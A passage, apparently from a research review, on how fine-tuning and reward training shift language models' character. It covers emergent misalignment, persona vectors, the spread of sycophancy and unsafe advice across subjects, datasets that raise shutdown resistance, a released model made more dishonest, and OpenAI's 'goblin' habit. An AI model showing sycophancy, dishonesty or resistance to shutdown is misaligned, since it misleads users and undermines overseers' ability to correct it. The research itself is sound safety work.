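|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
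| Olmo | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

Bad medical advice in conversational form had more in common with a taste for bad music, also expressed in conversation, than with the same advice written as code. In one case, removing the direction found with insecure code made a model trained on medical advice more misaligned.

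Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a change of persona. When they told a model to be evil, distance from the training data made no difference, as one would expect if the whole character had changed. This is good evidence against a complete switch to an evil persona, but weaker evidence against a conditional one, because a model that links a character to one situation would also express it most strongly in similar situations.

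Some apparent changes of character may come from even simpler properties of the text. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few good examples cured misaligned models almost immediately, but much of this effect depended on a difference in length between the good and bad answers. With the lengths evened out, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

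Another possibility is that fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety training. A commenter on a related forum experiment, *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, suggested this, but another doubted it because recent base models have already seen a great deal of text by well-behaved chatbots. The profanity experiment also counts against forgetting as the whole cause, because the model fine-tuned on polite answers did not become malicious.

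### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to measure a change of character inside a model. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. For the trait "evil", it prompts a model to answer the same questions once as an evil assistant and once as a kind one, and records the activations. The vector is

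v = average activation when the trait is present − average activation when it is absent.

Steering a model along v, as in the experiments with toxicity, strengthens or weakens the trait.

Chen and colleagues made vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. They fine-tuned two small models on various datasets and measured how far each model's activations moved along each vector. Movement along a trait's vector had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.97 with the change in that trait, and of 0.34 to 0.86 with changes in the other traits. The vectors therefore track particular traits, but they also partly track a general shift that affects several traits together.

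This measurement requires a model that has already been fine-tuned. To check a dataset in advance, Chen and colleagues had the original model write its own answers to the training requests and compared them with the training answers:

projection difference = average of (activation for training answer − activation for model's own answer) · v / |v|.

A large positive value means that the training answers show more of the trait than the model's own answers would, so training on them will probably increase it. The comparison matters because some requests call for a trait. For example, a story about a murderer may score high for evil, but the model has little to learn from it if it would have written much the same story. The method predicted changes in the models' traits and also worked on individual examples, including some that a language model filter had missed.

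Chen and colleagues also tried steering during training. They pushed the activations towards the unwanted trait while the model learned, and stopped when training ended. Because the steering already supplied the trait, there was less pressure to build it into the weights, much as an inoculation prompt provides another reason for bad behaviour. This limited the drift with little loss of general ability. Steering away from the trait after training also reduced it, but lowered the models' MMLU scores more.

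Persona vectors do not show whether a model has inferred a speaker. Marks and colleagues report that the evil vector can be broken down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. A model might represent a character who engages in all three, or it might have learned that they tend to occur in the same texts, so that strengthening one also strengthens the others. The bird names can be explained in the same two ways, since old names and old facts come from the same period as well as the same speaker.

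Researchers could separate these readings by finding two traits that belong to the same kind of person but rarely occur in the same documents. If training a model on one trait still produced the other, shared context would be a poor explanation.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes traits for which the standard procedure finds no usable vector, although one taken from a related fine-tuned model can work. The paper does not settle whether a set of vectors remains valid after fine-tuning.

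### How far a trait spreads

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and on sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions. To measure how far each trait spread, they compared how often it appeared in the subject used for training and in other subjects.

To compare the two rates, they used the probit scale, which converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve. On this scale, 50 per cent is 0 and 84 per cent is about 1. The results lay close to a straight line:

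probit(rate in other subject) = a + b × probit(rate in training subject).

The slope b measures how strongly the trait spreads as the model learns it. For each pair of subjects, nearly the same line fitted different models and training settings. Shorter training, for example, reduced the spread mainly because the model learned less.

Training only certain layers of the model did change the slope. For the spread of unsafe advice from medicine to home repairs, the slope b was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. As an invented example, suppose 10 per cent of repair answers are unsafe when half of medical answers are. If the medical rate rose to 84 per cent, the repair rate would rise to 26 per cent with the steeper slope and 18 per cent with the shallower one.

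Sycophancy spread almost completely to other subjects. Models trained to flatter users about the law flattered them about as often on finance, security and sport, whichever layers the researchers had trained. The fitted lines also predicted sycophancy well in models left out of the fit, with a median R² of 0.94 (1 is a perfect prediction), compared with 0.67 for unsafe advice. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test a purely stylistic trait such as swearing, so it is unclear which of these patterns a register would follow.

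Their method predicts how far a known trait will spread, but a developer may not know which trait to look for. To study this problem, Ye and colleagues built a collection of 6,575 small datasets with unexpected effects, each containing about 150 requests and answers. They used an automated search to look for datasets that seemed ordinary but made models trained on them more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or writing as if in the nineteenth century. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised.

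The search used a very small model, Qwen3 1.7B, but 72 per cent of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models tested. For the nineteenth-century persona, the figure was 85 per cent. However, the effects were often modest.

Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. The 21 who passed an attention check were right 63 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time, because most of the datasets caused several behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was right 86 per cent of the time on the same datasets, but many of its correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which 67 per cent of the datasets caused. When only the behaviour the search had aimed for counted as correct, the researchers were right 21 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 57 per cent, compared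 with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

The expert readers' poor results may be evidence against the idea that these effects came from a recognisable kind of speaker. But the search favoured datasets whose effects other models had failed to predict, so the collection can't show how often a reader could spot the speaker in ordinary training data. Models may also pick up clues to a speaker that people overlook.

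The same problem has occurred outside experiments. According to Ye and colleagues, Anthropic discovered only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made the model more dishonest.

### Goblins

Under the persona selection model, later training mostly draws on characters from pretraining, but reinforcement learning could be a separate source of character. Marks and colleagues point out that a network can learn to play chess or Go from rewards alone, without imitating human games or drawing on a human character. As developers use more reinforcement learning, language models might acquire habits that no character in their pretraining text had.

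Training with rewards might also affect which character a model uses. Marks and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to keep users talking. It could learn to switch to whichever persona held a user's attention, even if none of the personas had that aim. Developers greatly increased training with rewards during 2025. Marks and colleagues had not noticed their theory becoming less accurate over that period, but they think it could in the future.

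OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which a reward spread a verbal habit. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's responses. The models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. The habit was strongest in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, in which the model was instructed to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times as high as in the rest of ChatGPT.

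OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets investigators checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. OpenAI had applied the reward only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions of the creatures became more common in those answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt.

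Later training may have reinforced the habit. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for further fine-tuning, so a phrase that began as a by-product of one reward can enter the general training data, where the next model learns it as part of normal writing. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5.

The case shows that a verbal habit can spread beyond the personality it was trained for. OpenAI measured only word use, and did not report whether answers outside the Nerdy personality had also become more playful or more enthusiastic about science. If they had, the model might have come to treat the Assistant as a nerdier character. Rewarding creature words in training would be enough to explain the spread of those words alone.

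Marks and colleagues describe a preference that appeared even when the model was writing as the user rather than the Assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a probability exercise, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. Claude continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many versions of the test, the pretrained model behind Claude typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. They suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into other characters the model writes, but they also consider that the model itself may have acquired preferences.

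OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to its coding agent, Codex.
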